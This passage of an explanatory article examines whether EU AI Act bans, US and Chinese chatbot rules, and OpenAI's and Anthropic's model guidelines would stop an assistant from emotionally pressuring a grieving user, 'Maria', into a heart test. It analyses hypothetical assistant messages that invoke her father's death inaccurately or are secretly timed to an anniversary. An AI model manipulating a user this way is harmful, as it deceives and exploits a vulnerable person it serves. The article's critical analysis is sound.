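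A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, whether or not they use a manipulative technique. It also applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, so it too would probably allow pressure that helps. The vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and grief is not on that list. Loneliness might count as a social situation, but the preamble's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and the European Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

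In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, and that such lists treat a changing condition as a fixed trait. Someone may become vulnerable after a diagnosis or a divorce, for example. They want AI systems to respond to the situation a conversation reveals, without permanently labelling the user. Maria would appear on few lists, yet she is probably easier to hurt on the anniversary than on other days. But an assistant that can recognise such a day could use that knowledge to press her as well as to be gentle with her.

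### Has anyone enforced the bans?

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a year after the bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. One reason, according to the European Commission's May 2026 *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, is that the rules on enforcement apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities.

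The same report considers whether to change the list of banned practices. Most of the member states in the discussion saw no need, largely because nobody had experience with the bans yet. In a public consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission decided to keep monitoring companion apps, mental-health chatbots and addictive design. It thinks that Article 5 may already cover the most harmful of these, and that a chatbot that qualifies as a medical device must follow the much stricter rules for such devices.

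A company that complies with the AI Act can still break other laws. Data-protection law may forbid it from using a health disclosure to pressure the user at all. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices, but it concerns people's decisions as customers, so it would apply more clearly to guilt-tripping someone into renewing a subscription than into having a heart test.

### Laws on companion and therapy chatbots

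New York and California have laws specifically for chatbots, but these deal more with crises and disclosure than with persuasion. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. It defines a companion partly by whether it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters, so Maria's assistant might qualify. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders for minors to take breaks. Neither law would stop an assistant from telling an adult that she is choosing to hurt her daughter.

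In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed professionals there may use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it conduct therapy. The law concerns mental health, so it doesn't cover an assistant that nags Maria about her heart.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that come closer to Maria's problem. The draft would forbid providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation, or from setting emotional traps that lead them into unreasonable decisions. Keeping an appointment for a heart test is a reasonable decision, so the second rule could leave the same gap as the European ban. The first rule might avoid that gap, because it concerns harm from the manipulation itself.

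### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies can set stricter rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids an assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently on 18 August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention new guidance on teenagers, false premises and models' limits, but no change to the rule on steering.

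It is unclear whether getting Maria to her test would be the assistant's own agenda. If she has always wanted to live to see her grandchildren, someone could argue that the agenda is hers. OpenAI's explanation of the rule weakens that argument, because OpenAI wants the assistant to support people's thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". Taken literally, that wording would forbid even the plain advice.

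OpenAI presumably doesn't mean that. Elsewhere it compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. It is stricter about purely personal choices. When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI wants the assistant to help her think and counts the answer "Honestly? Yes" as a violation. The decision to have a heart test is partly medical and partly personal, so it falls in between.

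Several other rules in the same document affect what the assistant could send her.

| Subject | What OpenAI asks of the assistant | What it means for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Tell no lies, even white lies, and don't covertly pursue goals that shape the interaction without disclosure and consent | The assistant shouldn't tell her she is "doing what he did", or hide why it chose the anniversary |
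| Emotional closeness | Don't escalate it; "talking to you makes me so happy" is part of an example of a bad reply | The conditional message shouldn't begin by saying how much the assistant has liked being there for her |
| Medical questions | Give information without definitive advice, and suggest a professional where appropriate | The assistant should encourage her to ask the clinic how much the test matters |
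| Uncertainty | Express it when it should affect what the user does | The assistant should admit that it doesn't know how likely she is to be ill |
| Personalisation | In ChatGPT, never let it override rules above the lowest level of authority | Knowing her well doesn't entitle the assistant to relax the more important rules |

The honesty rule is a default that OpenAI, or a developer who builds an app on its models, can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use its own instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Outside developers have more freedom, subject to OpenAI's usage policies, so a health app built on the same model might conceal things from Maria that ChatGPT should tell her.

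Anthropic deals with emotion more directly in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. These standards are easier to apply to Maria's case than the question of whose agenda the heart test serves. The family-history message meets them. The father's-death message fails because it is inaccurate, and the timed message fails because it depends on saying nothing about the date.

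If the assistant is right about the test, EU law probably bans none of the six messages. The companies' rules forbid the lies and hidden aims in some of the messages and discourage the show of affection in the conditional one. The rules leave more to judgement when a painful statement is true. Neither company says how vividly an assistant may describe a real danger, or how many times it may raise the subject after Maria has said no.

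### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says its models don't yet fully meet it. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in an unfamiliar case.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests OpenAI built to measure the difference. OpenAI believes the results show broad improvement over time. But the tests try to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples, so a good result can't show what a model would write to someone whose father's death has been in its notes for months.

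HUSH-Bench doesn't fill this gap, because its harmless requests gave the models no reason to press anyone. A closer test would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model Maria's notes, have a simulated Maria reject its first piece of advice, and count how often the model mentions how her father died in its next message.
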